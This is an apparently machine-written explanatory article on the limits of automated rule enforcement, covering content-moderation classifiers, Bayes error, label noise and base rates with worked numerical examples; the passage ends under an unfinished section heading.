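# Irreducible error in automated rule enforcement: overlapping categories, disputed labels, base rates and unequal costs

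## What a rule-enforcing classifier does and the ways it errs

A rule-enforcing classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into violations and non-violations of a rule. Social networks run such programs on posts and photographs, and teachers run them on essays that students may have written with AI. The program computes a score from the data it is given about a case, and the people who run it decide how high the score must be before they act against someone.

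A rule-enforcing classifier can make a false accusation, by flagging an innocent case, or miss a violation, by failing to flag a real one. Engineers can remove some of these errors with more data or a better program. The rest is called irreducible error. It limits how well a machine can enforce a rule, and it forces a choice about which kind of error to tolerate, since the two rarely do equal harm.

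### From a written rule to a sanction

Platforms that ban threats define them differently. On Bluesky, a social network with about 41 million users, the label "threat" covers posts that promote violence or harm towards others, including by incitement or advocacy, according to the audit *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026). That wording leaves much open to interpretation. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) wrote Bluesky's policy out as instructions for AI models and added that hyperbole, dark humour and fiction with no clear threatening intent do not count. Under its *Violence and incitement* policy, Meta removes a threat of serious injury to a public figure only if it is credible, but removes the same words aimed at a private person whether or not they are credible.

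A program cannot measure intent, humour or credibility, so something measurable has to stand in for them. This substitution begins when the rules are drafted. *CoPE* (2025), a paper on a small labelling model, describes the policies that platforms give frontline reviewers as black-and-white codes meant to leave little room for personal judgement. Clauses that depend on facts outside the post may be left out altogether. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test for AI moderators built from the public policies of Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok, omits every rule that requires a user's private history. That is sensible for a test, but an enforcer of a rule against threats would often want that history.

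Next, people apply the code to examples, and each recorded verdict becomes a label. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes this process at Meta. Policy staff label a few hundred examples to set the standard, then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers, who produce a few hundred labels a week. The labels are now the classifier's target, and the policy affects it only through them. The classifier therefore depends heavily on how the labellers understood the question. *ThreatCore* (Bruni, Bardazzi and Tesconi, 2026) defined a threat for its labellers as an announcement of harm, injury or punishment to a target, made mainly to intimidate or coerce. That is narrower than Bluesky's rule, which also covers advocacy. The form of the question matters too. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras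 and colleagues, 2023) found that people who judge whether a case breaks a rule identify fewer violations than people who only report whether it contains what the rule forbids.

The classifier receives each new case as a set of features, which are the things it can observe, such as the words of a post or the pixels of a photograph. Meta's models also receive the account's name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent content. The most important information may be missing from the features. About four in five of the Bluesky posts labelled as threats are replies. The reviewers who re-checked a sample for Singh and colleagues could not see the conversation above each reply, and they often noted that they needed it to decide.

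The program computes a score from the features. Ideally, this score is the posterior probability η(x), the probability that a case with features x is a violation. Many scores measure something related instead. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* describes a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores the perceived impact of a comment on a conversation, using attributes such as "threat". According to an explanation quoted in a GitHub discussion, a toxicity score of 0.8 means that 8 in 10 people would perceive the comment as toxic. Such a score predicts the reactions of readers, who may never have seen the forum's rule. A score can be read as a posterior probability only if it is calibrated, so that, for example, about 80% of cases scored 0.8 are violations. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, an essay on detectors of AI-written text, points out that a reported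 "98%" may instead be a percentile or an estimated fraction of sentences.

The system then compares the score with a threshold and treats any case above it as a violation. Discourse, a program for running forums, can automatically flag a post when its "threat" score passes a level the forum has set. Bluesky leaves threats to human moderators, who take a median of 10.8 days to apply the label, but its published code applies thresholds to images. A sexual-activity score of 0.90 triggers the label "porn", while a score of 0.89 has no more effect than one of 0.10. Liu and colleagues set their threshold on a separate batch of labelled cases to meet a target for accuracy or cost. Even when the scores are decent, a badly placed threshold can make the system miss most violations. Bruni and colleagues applied the customary threshold of 0.7 to Perspective's threat score and caught 22% of explicit threats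 and about 0.5% of implicit ones.

The last step is the sanction. In its report on 2025, Bluesky (2026) describes four levels of severity, penalties that range from warnings to suspensions to a permanent ban, and human review of every appeal. Bluesky's *Updates to Our Moderation Process* puts threats of immediate real-world harm at the top level, where a user can lose their account for a first offence. Whoever attaches penalties to the classifier's flags therefore largely determines how much harm a false accusation does.

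### Four outcomes and the rates built on them

Suppose that a forum examines 1,000 posts, of which 40 are threats, and its classifier flags 50. The counts are invented.

| | Violation | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 30 (hits) | 20 (false accusations) | 50 |
| Not flagged | 10 (missed violations) | 940 (rightly left alone) | 950 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The table below lists four rates, and its last column calculates them for 1,000 random Bluesky posts. Singh and colleagues checked these posts by hand for harms of every kind, including threats, and judged 27 unsafe. Bluesky had flagged six of those 27 and none of the other 973.

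| Rate | Definition | Invented forum | Bluesky sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate, π | violations as a share of all cases examined | 40/1,000 = 4% | 27/1,000 = 2.7% |
| Hit rate (also sensitivity or recall) | flagged violations as a share of all violations | 30/40 = 75% | 6/27 = 22% |
| False positive rate | flagged innocent cases as a share of all innocent cases | 20/960 = 2.1% | 0/973 = 0% |
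| Precision | flagged violations as a share of all flagged cases | 30/50 = 60% | 6/6 = 100% |

Hit rate and precision are easy to confuse because both have the same 30 posts as their numerator. The hit rate divides them by the number of threats, while precision divides them by the number of flagged posts. If the forum had ten times as many innocent members, the hit rate would stay at 75%, but precision would fall because more innocent posts would produce more false accusations. Raising the threshold can only move cases from the flagged row to the unflagged one, so it never adds a false accusation or removes a missed violation.

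The overall error rate, 3% in the forum and 2.1% in the Bluesky sample, is a poor guide to either system, because a program that flagged nothing would err on only 4% of the forum's posts and 2.7% of Bluesky's. The Bluesky column shows no false flags among 973 innocent posts, which by a common statistical rule of thumb is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%. In a separate sample of 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled, the reviewers judged 163 to be safe. That sample gave equal weight to nine kinds of label, some of them rare, so 16% is not the network's average.

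### Where the errors come from

Some errors come from too little training or a poor model. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, distinguish two kinds. A trained program may fall short of the best program of its type, which more data fixes, or the best program of its type may fall short of the best possible rule, which requires a different type. Bruni and colleagues tested Phi-4, a language model of modest size, on threats. It judged posts first on their own and then with a note, extracted from each post by a language model, of who would do what harm to whom. With the notes, the share of implicit threats it caught rose from 46% to 91%. The posts were the same, so they had already contained the information it needed. Part of the gain came from trading missed threats for false alarms, as the share of harmless posts it recognised as harmless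 fell from 86% to 80%.

Overlap in the features, by contrast, causes errors that no amount of training can remove. Suppose 100 posts contain only the words "I'm going to kill you", and 30 are threats while 70 are banter between friends. A program that receives only the words must treat all 100 alike. It can flag none and miss 30 threats, or flag all and wrongly accuse 70 people. Here η(x) is 0.3. Adding up the unavoidable errors over every kind of case gives the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach with those features. Schnell attributes the overlap to the statistical experiment, not to "the ingenuity of the classifier."

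Real threats may overlap in this way. In *Perseus's Shield*, Hurt (2025) studied 14 authentic threatening texts and notes that when language is the only evidence, the usual signs of intent, such as stalking or buying a weapon, are missing. The heightened hostility came from the writers who did not go on to violence. Fourteen texts are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that a message's tone may be a poor guide to whether its threat is credible.

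Labels also cause errors. Bruni and colleagues re-examined about 15,700 posts that older collections had labelled as threats or violence, and found that 56% were not threats under their new definition. Some of this is label noise, meaning mistakes about a question that has a right answer. But one collection had a category for "judicial" threats, with many slogans such as "Lock her up!", and 4,510 of its 4,658 posts did not meet the new definition. Its compilers had a different idea of what a threat is, and had not misread the posts. When careful people who know the rule and the facts still disagree, the label is contested, and a sharper definition can settle it where checking again will not. The two people who relabelled the posts agreed almost perfectly because they had decided in advance what the rule forbids.

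Faults in software or data also cause errors. Singh and colleagues searched for posts that resembled ones Bluesky had labelled, ran them through its published rules, and found 36 unsafe posts that the system had missed. For 14 of them, the image-recognition service had returned high scores in categories that Bluesky's code does not use in any rule. If the omission was an oversight, a programmer could fix it quickly. The other 22 had scores somewhat below a threshold. A lower threshold would catch them, along with an unknown number of posts that break no rule, so these misses are better attributed to the choice of threshold than to a fault.

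"Irreducible" properly describes error from overlapping categories. It also describes error from disputed labels as long as the standard is what a reasonable person would say, because two reasonable people can label the same post differently. An authority that rules on the dispute removes this error by changing the standard. Errors from poor models, mistaken labels and broken software can be fixed, even if doing so is hard in practice. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in AI agents, describes one school that also counts the shortcomings of a chosen type of model as irreducible, since more data won't fix them. The narrower sense is more useful for judging enforcement because it keeps an operator from presenting a weak model's errors as unavoidable.

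Even in that sense, error is irreducible only for a given set of features. Bluesky's "self-harm" label, which software mostly applies from images, has appeared on posts that share an 1863 photograph of an enslaved man's scarred back as political commentary. A program that receives only the image may be unable to distinguish such scars from self-inflicted ones. Giving it the caption as well removes much of the difficulty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate this with a diagram in which two classes overlap along one feature and separate completely when a second is added. However, the program needs more data to learn from when a feature is added. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibration, observes that a new feature can also make a single case harder. For example, the message "See you tomorrow" looks harmless on its own but may be a threat if the sender has been stalking the recipient.

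It also depends on the population. With the same words and the same program, the 30 threats in 100 might be 2 among people who play games together and 60 among divorcing couples. More data helps only if it comes from the relevant population. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case in which every training example comes from one region and the question is about another. Unlimited further examples from the first region leave the uncertainty unchanged, while a single observation from the second removes it. A forum that labels only the posts its members report could have a similar problem with threats that nobody reports.

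### A numerical example

A simple model isolates the part of the error that comes from overlap. In it, one million cases each receive a score s. Scores for innocent cases follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and scores for violations follow a normal curve with mean 3 and the same standard deviation. Every label is correct, the software works, and the score captures all the relevant information in the features. Real scores are less regular. Liu and colleagues, for example, found that their reasoning models pushed scores towards the two extremes.

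The higher the score, the more strongly it favours a violation, so a single threshold t is the best form of rule. Write Φ(z) for the share of a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that lies below z. Then:

- false positive rate = 1 − Φ(t)
- hit rate = 1 − Φ(t − 3)
- expected false accusations = 1,000,000 × (1 − π) × [1 − Φ(t)]
- expected missed violations = 1,000,000 × π × Φ(t − 3)

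The base rate π is a fact about the population, and the threshold t is up to the enforcer.

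## Overlapping categories and the lowest error any classifier can reach

Overlap makes some error unavoidable, however a classifier works. Flagging every case with features x is wrong for the innocent share, 1 − η(x), and flagging none is wrong for the guilty share, η(x). Flagging therefore causes fewer errors exactly when η(x) exceeds one half. Statisticians call the rule "flag when η(x) is above one half" the Bayes classifier. It gives equal weight to false accusations and missed violations, so an enforcer who considers one worse than the other would use a different cut-off.

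### The error of the best rule

On cases with features x, the Bayes classifier errs with probability min(η(x), 1 − η(x)), the smaller of the two shares. Averaging over all cases, so that common features count for more than rare ones, gives its overall error:

Bayes error = average of min(η(x), 1 − η(x))

Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, define the Bayes error as the lowest error over all measurable functions, which include every rule anyone could program. The formula above gives the same number using only the probabilities. This is why Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*, can estimate the Bayes error from soft labels without seeing the cases.

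Randomizing decisions cannot reduce the error below this minimum. If a program flags cases that have features x with probability q, its error on those cases is q(1 − η(x)) + (1 − q)η(x). This is a weighted average of 1 − η(x) and η(x), so it cannot be lower than the smaller of the two. The limit applies however the program arrives at q and however many parameters it has.

A program that makes the wrong choice at x adds |2η(x) − 1| to its error rate there. If 30 of the 100 "I'm going to kill you" posts are threats, flagging all of them causes 70 errors and flagging none causes 30, a difference of 40. If 49 were threats, the wrong choice would cause 51 errors and the right choice 49, a difference of only two. A better program therefore reduces errors least in the cases where unavoidable error is highest.

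### Overlap measured as a distance

When violations and innocent cases are equally common, the Bayes error depends only on how much the features of the two groups overlap. The share of violations that have features x is p₁(x), and the share of innocent cases that have them is p₀(x). The invented figures below describe a forum whose moderators sort messages into three kinds.

| Kind of message | Share of threats, p₁ | Share of innocent messages, p₀ | Smaller of the two |
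|---|---|---|---|
| Names a time and place for an attack | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| "I'm going to kill you" and nothing else | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Insult without mention of harm | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The best rule flags the first two kinds, because each is more common among threats. It misses 10% of the threats and wrongly flags 30% of the innocent. The groups are equally large, so its overall error is the average of these two rates, 20%, which is half the overlap of 0.40 in the last column.

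The total variation distance measures the separation. It is half the sum of the differences |p₁(x) − p₀(x)|, here ½(0.45 + 0.15 + 0.60) = 0.60. The overlap and the distance always add up to 1, because the smaller of two numbers a and b equals ½(a + b − |a − b|), and the shares in each group sum to 1. Hence, for equally common classes:

Bayes error = ½ × overlap = ½(1 − total variation distance)

Schnell derives this identity for telling human essays from AI-written ones, a task where its practical importance is disputed. The distance is also the largest gap between hit rate and false positive rate that any rule can achieve. In the forum, the best rule has a hit rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 30%, so the gap is 0.60. A rule widens the gap by flagging features that are more common among violations than among other posts. Once it has flagged all of those, every further flag adds more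 to the false positive rate than to the hit rate.

If the distance is 0, the features carry no information and no program does better than a coin toss. Zero error requires a distance of 1, meaning that no features ever occur in both groups. Few rules about speech can meet that condition, because a single phrase that both a stalker and a friend might write is enough to violate it.

### The numerical example at equal base rates

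In the model with normal curves, let half of the million cases be violations. The curves, centred on 0 and 3, then cross at the midpoint, where a case is as likely to be a violation as not. The threshold is therefore 1.5, and the error is 1 − Φ(1.5), or 6.7%. That comes to about 33,400 false accusations and as many missed violations. (If violations were rarer, the best threshold would be higher.)

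Moving the threshold to 2 cuts false accusations to about 11,400 but increases missed violations to about 79,300, and the overall error rate rises to 9.1%. An enforcer may have good reason to prefer that mix, but no threshold removes the overlap, and every threshold other than 1.5 produces more errors in total.

If the enforcer obtains a second score for each case that separates the groups equally well and is independent of the first within each group, the best rule adds the two scores and flags any case whose sum exceeds 3. The sum averages 0 for innocent cases and 6 for violations, while its standard deviation grows only to √2, or about 1.41. The groups are now 4.24 standard deviations apart instead of 3, and the error falls to 1 − Φ(2.12), or 1.7%. This eliminates about 50,000 of the 67,000 errors.

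The people, their acts and the rule are the same as before. The earlier limit applied only to methods that used one score to tell the guilty from the innocent.

### When the deciding fact is missing

Many rules depend on a fact that the classifier's input contains little or no evidence of. In each row below, an innocent case and a violation can have exactly the same features.

| The rule forbids | The classifier receives | The deciding fact | An innocent case with the same features |
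|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening people | The words of a post | Intent | Banter between friends |
| Publishing intimate pictures of someone without consent | The picture | Consent | The same picture, published with that person's agreement |
| Praising a violent attack | The words of a post | Irony | A parody that repeats the praise word for word |
| Taking confidential files | A log of downloads | Authorisation | An employee whom a manager told to copy the files |

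Schnell formalizes this problem by letting Z be the full history of how something came about and the label be some function of Z. The classifier receives only X, the finished product, and has to infer the label from it. For example, one student may clearly be the author of an essay and still have used forbidden help, while another may have used a grammar tool that the teacher allowed. Even a perfect record of which words came from a machine would not settle whether a student broke the rule, because the essay does not show what the teacher allowed.

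If the deciding fact left no trace, η(x) would equal the base rate for every case, and no classifier could do better than treating all cases alike. Usually the fact does leave traces. A download at three in the morning is more suspicious than one at noon, and a laughing emoji makes a threat less likely to be serious. But such traces only partly separate the groups, and people can fake many of them. A classifier that relies on the emoji will wrongly accuse a friend who jokes without one.

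### What lowers the limit and what does not

Additional information about a case cannot raise the Bayes error, because a program can ignore it. It lowers the error only if it changes some decisions. Suppose the enforcer of the 100 identical posts learns which senders and recipients follow each other. They do in 60 of the posts, which contain 3 of the 30 threats, so the other 40 posts contain 27 threats and 13 jokes. The enforcer now flags those 40 and makes 16 errors instead of 30, flagging 13 jokes and missing 3 threats. Suppose instead that the enforcer learns only whether each post appeared on a weekday, and finds 20 threats among 50 weekday posts and 10 among 50 weekend posts. The day is informative, since the share of threats is twice as high on weekdays. But both shares are below one half, so the best rule still flags nothing and misses all 30 threats.

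A more detailed record of the same case can also help. Ushio and colleagues note that people find photographs harder to label, and are less certain of their labels, when the images have been shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. For text, Schnell points out that adding words cannot make the best classifier worse, but is not guaranteed to improve it, let alone reduce its error to zero. Any improvement depends on whether the added words differ between the groups.

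The same question arises when an enforcer sees several acts by each person. The table extends the numerical example to this case, assuming that either all of a person's acts are violations or none are. In the middle column, the scores are independent within each group. In the last column, they have a correlation of one half, as they might if some people always joke darkly and others never do.

| Acts observed per person | Lowest error, independent scores | Lowest error, correlation of one half |
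|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 4.2% |
| 4 | 0.13% | 2.9% |
| 10 | 0.0001% | 2.2% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 1.7% |

With correlated scores, a lifetime of posts provides no more information than two independent observations. The enforcer learns more precisely how a person writes, but the remaining errors concern innocent people who write like offenders. Watching a person for longer also shifts the judgment from a single message to a pattern of conduct. That is appropriate if the rule concerns a pattern, as a rule against harassment may. But a rule against threats concerns a particular message, and someone with twenty threats on record can still post a joke.

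An enforcer can also gather evidence by asking questions. In Alan Turing's imitation game, an interrogator questions a hidden respondent to find out whether it is a machine, and chooses each question based on earlier answers. Schnell shows that the lowest error is then ½(1 − D), where D is the largest total variation distance that any questioning strategy can produce. A fixed questionnaire is one such strategy, so allowing the questions to adapt cannot raise the lowest error. A teacher might ask a student to defend an argument under a new assumption, and a moderator might ask the recipient of a message whether it was a joke. Records made at the time, such as a signed history of an essay's drafts, can similarly add evidence that the essay itself lacks, though a valid signature does not prove that the history is true or complete.

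More training data and larger models bring a program closer to η(x), but they can't reduce its error below that of someone who already knows η(x) exactly. *Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression* (2025), a paper on forecasting how large computer systems will perform, tests for such a limit by grouping cases that look identical to the program and measuring how much their outcomes vary within each group. That variation is the lowest squared error any program can reach. The test works only where identical inputs recur, which happens with short stock phrases but rarely with essays.

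Some experimental evidence also supports this. *JUCAL* compares groups of language models trained on a tenth of the examples with groups trained on all of them, across six text collections. With more examples, the models' estimated uncertainty from lack of knowledge fell substantially, but their estimate of the uncertainty inherent in the data usually showed no systematic decline. These are the models' own estimates, so they illustrate the theory more than they test it.

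A larger language model may recognise slang or allusions that a smaller one misses, but that only brings its error closer to the limit. If a model can search for the sender's earlier posts, it has new features that lower the limit, and the same search results would lower it for a small model too.

### Whether any uncertainty is truly irreducible

Textbooks divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the process that produces the data, while epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance that more information could remove. Hüllermeier and Waegeman contrast a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may give each answer a probability of one half, just as for the coin, but a dictionary can settle only the question about the word.

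The line between the two kinds of uncertainty is less firm than the example suggests. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, illustrates aleatoric uncertainty with a ruler, whose readings of a table's length keep varying when the measurement is repeated. This noise is irreducible when predicting the next reading but reducible when estimating the table's length, because the average of many readings normally gets closer and closer to that length. Even the coin is a doubtful case, since Hüllermeier and Waegeman make an exception for Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the position and motion of every particle. They conclude that the two kinds are not absolute, and cite the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who wrote in 2009 that an uncertainty can be aleatoric in one model and epistemic in another. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) takes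 the same view of physical measurement, where a richer model may explain what is noise in a simpler one.

*Position*, a recent critique, goes further. It lists seven schools of thought on the two terms and finds that some contradict each other. Suppose a moderator meets an unfamiliar code word and knows that it is either always a threat or always harmless. Schools that measure epistemic uncertainty by disagreement among the remaining explanations would put the moderator's at its maximum, while schools that count the remaining explanations would put it near the minimum, since only two are left. The Bayes error is the same under either definition. For the code word, η(x) is either 0 or 1, so the unavoidable error is zero, however unsure the moderator feels.

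The paper's other main example is a chatbot that can ask follow-up questions. At any moment in the conversation, what the user has said leaves some uncertainty that no model could remove, but one more question may remove it. *Position* finds it defensible to call this uncertainty either reducible or irreducible, and cites Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's view that the label is a choice, which people use to tell each other which uncertainties they mean to reduce. It also anticipates the objection that a new question merely adds a feature, and replies that a chatbot's input is always a string of text, so the set of possible inputs formally never changes. This defence seems weak, because the strings that exist after one message and those that exist after five follow different distributions, each with its own Bayes error. The lowest error the program can reach therefore depends on when it is required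 to decide.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) calls the two-way division incoherent because researchers use it for more than two distinct quantities. It instead defines uncertainty as the loss that a decision-maker expects from the best available choice. The irreducible part is the loss that would remain, on average, after unlimited new data. Calculating it requires specifying the loss, the learning method and how the new data will be gathered. If the loss is the number of errors, the learning method is good enough to find η(x), and the new data come from the same population with the same features, the irreducible part at x is min(η(x), 1 − η(x)). Its average over all cases is the Bayes error, so the proposal is still compatible with a lowest achievable error.

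How data is gathered matters most in Young's two-region case, where examples from one region give no information about the other. Young proves that a common definition of epistemic uncertainty is incompatible with a common way of measuring it. Researchers define it as the part of uncertainty that vanishes with more training data, and they measure it by how much a hidden fact would reveal about the answer. In this case the hidden fact would reveal the whole answer, yet more data gathered the usual way removes none of the uncertainty. Young therefore splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data can remove and a part that only data from elsewhere can remove. Neither part belongs to the Bayes error, since a person who knew η(x) would have neither.

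An operator may still mistake reducible error for irreducible error. Young trained eight small neural networks on such a problem and measured their disagreement, a common gauge of epistemic uncertainty. It fell from 0.231 to 0.00035 during training, while the true epistemic uncertainty stayed at 0.368. Calibration checks do not expose the problem either. Models that agree and have well-calibrated scores may therefore seem to have reached the lowest possible error, even though a few examples from a neglected group would improve them.

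*JUCAL* offers the main reply to the critics. It defines aleatoric uncertainty as the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the exact probability of each label given the features. Additional examples do not change it, but additional useful features reduce it on average. According to *JUCAL*, much of the disagreement reported in *Position* arises because some schools count the shortcomings of overly simple models as aleatoric, and it disappears once the models are flexible enough. The mathematics behind that claim guarantees that a suitable neural network exists, but not that training will find it. This limitation does not affect the definition, which refers to the probabilities themselves and not to any model of them.

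A deeper objection is that there may be no such probabilities to know. *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions* (2024) argues that no true distribution lies behind data about the social world, and that researchers mistake reducing error for progress towards one. If so, there is no true η(x) for a new post and no Bayes error to discover. For a short stock phrase, η(x) can still be defined as a proportion, such as 30% if that share of the posts on a forum last year that consisted of these five words were threats. This definition fails for long posts because nearly all of them are unique. Each was either a threat or not, so every proportion is 0 or 1, and a program that memorised last year's long posts would make no errors on them but would be useless this year. To speak of a lowest possible error for new long posts, one has to assume that they resemble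 the old ones in some stable way.

The reply to the critics therefore holds, but with conditions. Once the features, the population and the standard for a correct label are fixed, the lowest possible error follows mathematically. For short, frequent messages, it can be estimated almost entirely by counting. For long texts, the estimate depends on a model of how people write, and people change how they write when they know a program will process the text. The features are also often fixed only because the operator has decided not to look for others.

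### Reasons to leave the limit where it is

That decision can be right. In the numerical example, the second score might come from people's private messages. Using it prevents about 50,000 errors, but the enforcer has to read the messages of a million people, half of whom have done nothing wrong. Collecting the data also creates a new danger. Ishida and colleagues mention privacy and the cost of storing data and protecting it against a breach. They give the example of doctors who examine and question patients but store only their decision and how confident they were.

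Asking people is less intrusive but takes time, and their answers may not help. *Position* notes that users will abandon a chatbot that asks too many questions, and that they may not know the missing fact. A person under suspicion also has a reason to give an unhelpful answer. A model with more features needs more labelled examples, so an enforcer with few examples may pay for the extra features and still make more errors.

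Using the second score only in uncertain cases may preserve much of the benefit while intruding on fewer people's privacy. Suppose the enforcer looks at it only when the first score lies between 0.5 and 2.5, where the probability of a violation is roughly between 5% and 95%. This range covers 30% of cases. The error rate falls to 2.0%, compared with 1.7% if the enforcer looks at the second score in every case. The other 70% keep their privacy, but there are about 2,800 more errors per million cases. Real scores will be less tidy, but in general a second score seldom changes the decision when the first leaves little doubt.

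A platform can also change the rule so that the missing fact no longer matters. Meta's rule on threats against private individuals, for example, applies whether or not the threat is credible. A classifier for that rule needs no evidence of credibility, and its error rate may well be lower. The friend who was joking still loses the post, but the removal no longer counts as an error.

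## What wrong labels and contested labels do to a classifier

The definition of the Bayes error assumes that every case has a correct label, but the people who label cases make mistakes and disagree with each other. Correcting mistakes makes noisy labels more accurate, but it cannot settle a contested label, because there is no mistake to correct.

### Why a count of disagreements is not enough

Suppose three of five raters (people who supply labels) call a post a threat. Perhaps all five are unsure or careless, and each would call it a threat 60% of the time. Or perhaps 60% of people firmly believe it is a threat and 40% firmly believe it is not. Both situations produce a 3 to 2 split equally often, so the split doesn't show which one produced it. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), a paper on panels of AI judges, notes a related weakness in a common measure of disagreement. The measure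 depends only on how the votes split, so a unanimous panel scores zero whether it is right or wrong.

Asking the same people again helps separate slips from stable opinions. Careless raters repeat their own verdict with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%, while firm believers always repeat it. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) applies this idea to the repeated questions that many labeled datasets include as attention checks, using them to estimate how often raters depart from their usual answer.

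But a stable answer can still be wrong. A rater who does not know that a code word refers to murder will mislabel it every time. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, therefore distinguish four sources of variation: difficult cases, raters' lasting habits, momentary lapses and differences of interpretation. In one illustration, one rater always finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive and another never does, but both give varying answers to "Oh, that's just perfect" because the remark is ambiguous. They also look for pairs of raters who regularly endorse each other's judgments, which suggests a shared interpretation. They caution that this is not proof, since the raters may share a bad shortcut, or one cluster may be experts and another novices.

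Another test is to give raters more context, expertise and time. According to *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023), this reduces unwanted disagreement, while differences of opinion remain. Explaining the code word would settle that dispute. But as *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) points out, a single post often attracts both kinds of disagreement, so an operator can rarely sort posts cleanly into noisy and contested.

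### How mistaken labels shift the decision

Let ρ0 be the rate at which labellers mark innocent cases as violations, and ρ1 the rate at which they mark violations as innocent. A case with features x can get a violation label in two ways. Either it is a violation and the labeller is right, which has probability (1 − ρ1)η, or it is innocent and the labeller is wrong, which has probability ρ0(1 − η). The sum is the noisy posterior, the probability that the case carries a violation label:

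noisy posterior = (1 − ρ1)η + ρ0(1 − η) = (1 − ρ0 − ρ1)η + ρ0

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove a general version in which the two rates may vary from case to case. A classifier trained on many such labels learns the noisy posterior instead of η. If ρ0 and ρ1 are constant and sum to less than 1, the noisy posterior rises with η, so the classifier still ranks cases correctly. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), a paper on sorting particles, concludes that the only difficulty is choosing the threshold.

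When the two rates both equal ρ, even that difficulty disappears for an enforcer who weighs both errors equally. The formula then becomes:

noisy posterior − ½ = (1 − 2ρ)(η − ½)

If ρ is below one half, the factor 1 − 2ρ is positive, and the noisy posterior exceeds one half exactly when η does. The best decision is therefore the same even if 40% of labels are wrong. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) shows that neural networks trained on such labels approach the best decision as the data grow without limit. Noise makes the cases harder to tell apart, so the networks need more data. At ρ = 0.4, a case with η = 0.7 has a noisy posterior of only 0.54.

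When the label-error rates ρ0 and ρ1 are unequal, a classifier that flags when the noisy posterior exceeds ½ is flagging when the true posterior η exceeds (½ − ρ0)/(1 − ρ0 − ρ1) instead of ½.

| Labelling mistakes | ρ0 | ρ1 | The classifier flags when η exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 20% of each group | 0.2 | 0.2 | 50% |
| 40% of violations marked innocent | 0 | 0.4 | 83% |
| 20% of innocent cases marked as violations | 0.2 | 0 | 37.5% |

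A classifier becomes lenient if its labellers overlook violations and harsh if they are too quick to find them. Collecting more labels from the same people does not correct either tendency.

Menon and colleagues also show that one half is the only threshold that stays correct when labellers mislabel both groups at the same rate. Suppose an enforcer wants to act only when η is above 0.9, and labellers get 10% of each group wrong. The noisy posterior then lies between 0.1 and 0.9, so a threshold of 0.9 flags nobody. The equivalent threshold on the noisy posterior is 0.82.

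The enforcer needs to know the noise rates to make that correction. They can be estimated from a sample of carefully checked cases, but not from noisy labels alone, because a score that never exceeds 0.9 might reflect bad labels or real overlap between threats and banter. To estimate the rates without checked cases, Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues (2013), in *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise*, assume, roughly, that some kinds of case are practically always violations and others practically never. Their method attributes as much of the confusion as possible to bad labels. If no phrase is unique to threats, the assumption fails, and an enforcer who relies on it will underestimate the Bayes error.

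### When violations are rare

A small rate of labelling errors does the most damage to the labels when violations are rare. Suppose 1% of a million cases are violations, and labellers get 1% of violations and 1% of non-violations wrong. They correctly label 9,900 violations but also label 9,900 non-violations as violations, so half of the cases labelled as violations are not violations.

| | Labelled violation | Labelled innocent | Total |
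|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Innocent cases | 9,900 | 980,100 | 990,000 |
| Total | 19,800 | 980,200 | 1,000,000 |

If innocent cases outnumber violations 99 to 1 and labels are 99% accurate for both, half of all violation labels are wrong. This is because the number of innocent cases mislabeled as violations equals the number of violations labeled correctly.

Training can still work despite the 9,900 wrong violation labels. If they are spread evenly, every kind of innocent case is still labeled innocent 99% of the time, and the best decision does not change. But human mistakes tend to cluster on cases that look like violations. If all 9,900 fell on 15,000 dark jokes, about two thirds of those jokes would be labeled violations, and a classifier would learn to flag such jokes.

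Wrong labels distort test results even when the mistakes are spread evenly. A perfect classifier flags exactly the 10,000 true violations. Measured against these labels, it finds only 9,900 of 19,800 supposed violations, a hit rate of 50%. It also appears to have made 100 false accusations, all against people who did break the rule. A classifier that finds only 90% of the true violations, with no false accusations, would score 45%, so the noise shrinks the apparent gap between the two from 10 percentage points to 5. Blanchard and colleagues give the general formula, in which a perfect classifier's measured miss rate equals the share of violation labels that are wrong. An operator who believed the 50% figure might lower the threshold to catch violations that never happened, and accuse innocent people as a result.

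### What contested labels rule out

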